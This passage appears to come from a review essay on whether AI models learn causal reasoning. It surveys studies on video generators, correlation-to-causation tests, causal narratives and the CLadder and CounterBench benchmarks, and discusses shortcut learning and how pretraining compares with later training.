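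Video models have a similar weakness. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of simple moving and colliding shapes. The generators were almost perfect on new videos with familiar speeds and sizes but failed outside those ranges, and scaling up did not fix this. They tended to imitate the most similar training example, matching by colour first, then size, speed and finally shape. Training on more combinations of familiar objects did help the generators handle new combinations. The models were small and trained on artificial scenes, so the result doesn't measure what current commercial video models can do.

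### From correlation to causation

Tests of trained language models usually examine only the answers, which makes it harder to tell how a model reached them. In some tests, the prompt describes correlations and the model must work out what they imply about causes. For example, rain and the cleaning truck are independent, but each correlates with a wet street. If there are no hidden confounders, it follows that the wet street causes neither. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2024), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models on abstract problems of this kind, and the models did little better than chance. Further training on such problems helped, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

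In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked models to write news headlines for 100 abstracts about absurd correlations. GPT-4o mini presented the correlation as causal in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. In an earlier study, 22% of human-written press releases exaggerated in the same way. The headlines may reflect how the models write more than what they believe, since exaggerated headlines are common in their training text.

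Both sets of scores are from models that are now old, and neither describes what current models can do.

### Stories that contradict common knowledge

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier work on stories that mention effects before causes. They also test stories that conflict with what a model has learned about the world. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her unusually happy. The model has to say whether the job led to her happiness in this story.

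For a more realistic test, the researchers took causal chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web. They asked GPT-4o which links it considered atypical and compared its accuracy on those links with its accuracy on the others. As in the earlier tests, GPT-4o either answered directly or listed the whole chain, and the researchers took the answer from the list.

| Type of story | Link | Direct answer | Answer from the listed chain |
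|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | Typical | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Written by a language model | Atypical | 67.2% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web | Typical | 90.9% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web | Atypical | 52.1% | 93.2% |

The stories were clear enough for people, since two graduate students independently reconstructed the exact chain for at least 97% of a sample. As with the reversed stories, GPT-4o could usually extract the chain but used a shortcut when it answered directly. Here, the shortcut was to rely on common knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, raising its accuracy on atypical links in the web stories to 57.6%.

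More pretraining does not seem to solve this problem. In the artificial stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on unusual links than the Llama 3.1 models, possibly because they had learned more about the usual ones. GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, closed the gap between stories told forwards and backwards and handled conflicts with common knowledge significantly better than the other models.

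### Causal problems from a generator

CLadder, a test that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, contains yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal diagram, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. A program calculates the correct answer. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and found that accuracy had risen from 71% for GPT-4 to 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. They argue that the newer models probably learned shortcuts from CLadder questions in their training data.

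Some of the questions have shortcuts. Many questions about treatments can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. In questions about colliders, the answer depends only on whether the question is about one thing affecting another or not affecting it.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, certain words and a few of the probabilities. It got 86.8% of the questions right. They also trained four language models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters on CLadder questions. The models' earlier training had probably included few or none of these questions, and their initial scores ranged from 52% to 64%. After 2,000 examples all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 all scored above 94%.

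Other experiments tested what trained models rely on. Removing the causal diagram and the background information, separately or together, lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

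These results show that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. They don't show that every correct answer came from a shortcut. Many questions are about familiar subjects, so a model could fill in missing information from what it knows about the world. The scores on particular kinds of question are also hard to explain by shortcuts alone:

| System | All questions | Colliders | Deterministic counterfactuals |
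|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on the collider questions, which have the simplest shortcut. If it had learned CLadder's patterns, it should have done well on them. Deterministic counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a system without chance. The random forest's features were useless for these questions, but both models got over 93% right when they could reason. They may have used subtler patterns, but actual reasoning is at least as plausible an explanation.

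Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions about variables with abstract names. Every language model they had not trained on CLadder scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% with reasoning. The random forest scored 79.1%, although they had trained it only on CLadder.

This is evidence against the models having a general ability to answer counterfactual questions. But it is odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, and that reasoning made no clear difference. The prompts asked for one-word answers, which may have contributed. Testing different instructions and checking how the models reached their answers would help to settle this. Nobody seems to have published CLadder or CounterBench scores for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

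### Pretraining or later training

The Othello and orbit networks learned only by predicting their data, so the decoding and editing results are evidence about self-supervised learning. The same is true of the network that Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained on artificial causal systems. Scores from GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5 Thinking are much harder to attribute to self-supervised learning, because developers also train such models on selected or artificial examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Many products also let models run code or search the web. If a model solves a causal problem by writing a program, the result demonstrates the ability of the whole system rather than what the model learned from next-token prediction.

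Later training could improve causal answers in at least two ways. It could give the model new information, or teach it to use information it already has. A model that changes a program and checks whether it still works is running an experiment, which gives it evidence that a log of other people's programs might lack. GPT-4o's results on stories suggest there is room for the second kind of improvement, since it could list the right causes but often failed to use them when it answered directly.

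The comparisons available so far don't separate these explanations. GPT-5 Thinking differs from GPT-4o in both its pretraining and its later training. Clarke and colleagues tested the same models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 9 points and GPT-5.2's by 15. This comparison measures the effect of reasoning while answering, in models that had already completed every stage of training. Their experiment with 2,000 extra examples isolates one later stage, but it shows only that such training can raise a score quickly, possibly through shortcuts.

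A better test would give the same causal problems to versions of one model saved at several points in its training. OLMo would suit this because its developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Models that have only been pretrained often follow instructions badly, so researchers would need to compare the probabilities of different answers or give worked examples, as in the earlier experiment with Chinchilla. They could also decode and edit the same causal variable in each version. If the variable already affects the output after pretraining, later training may only have made it easier to use. If it appears only after reinforcement learning, self-supervised learning was not enough to produce it in that model.
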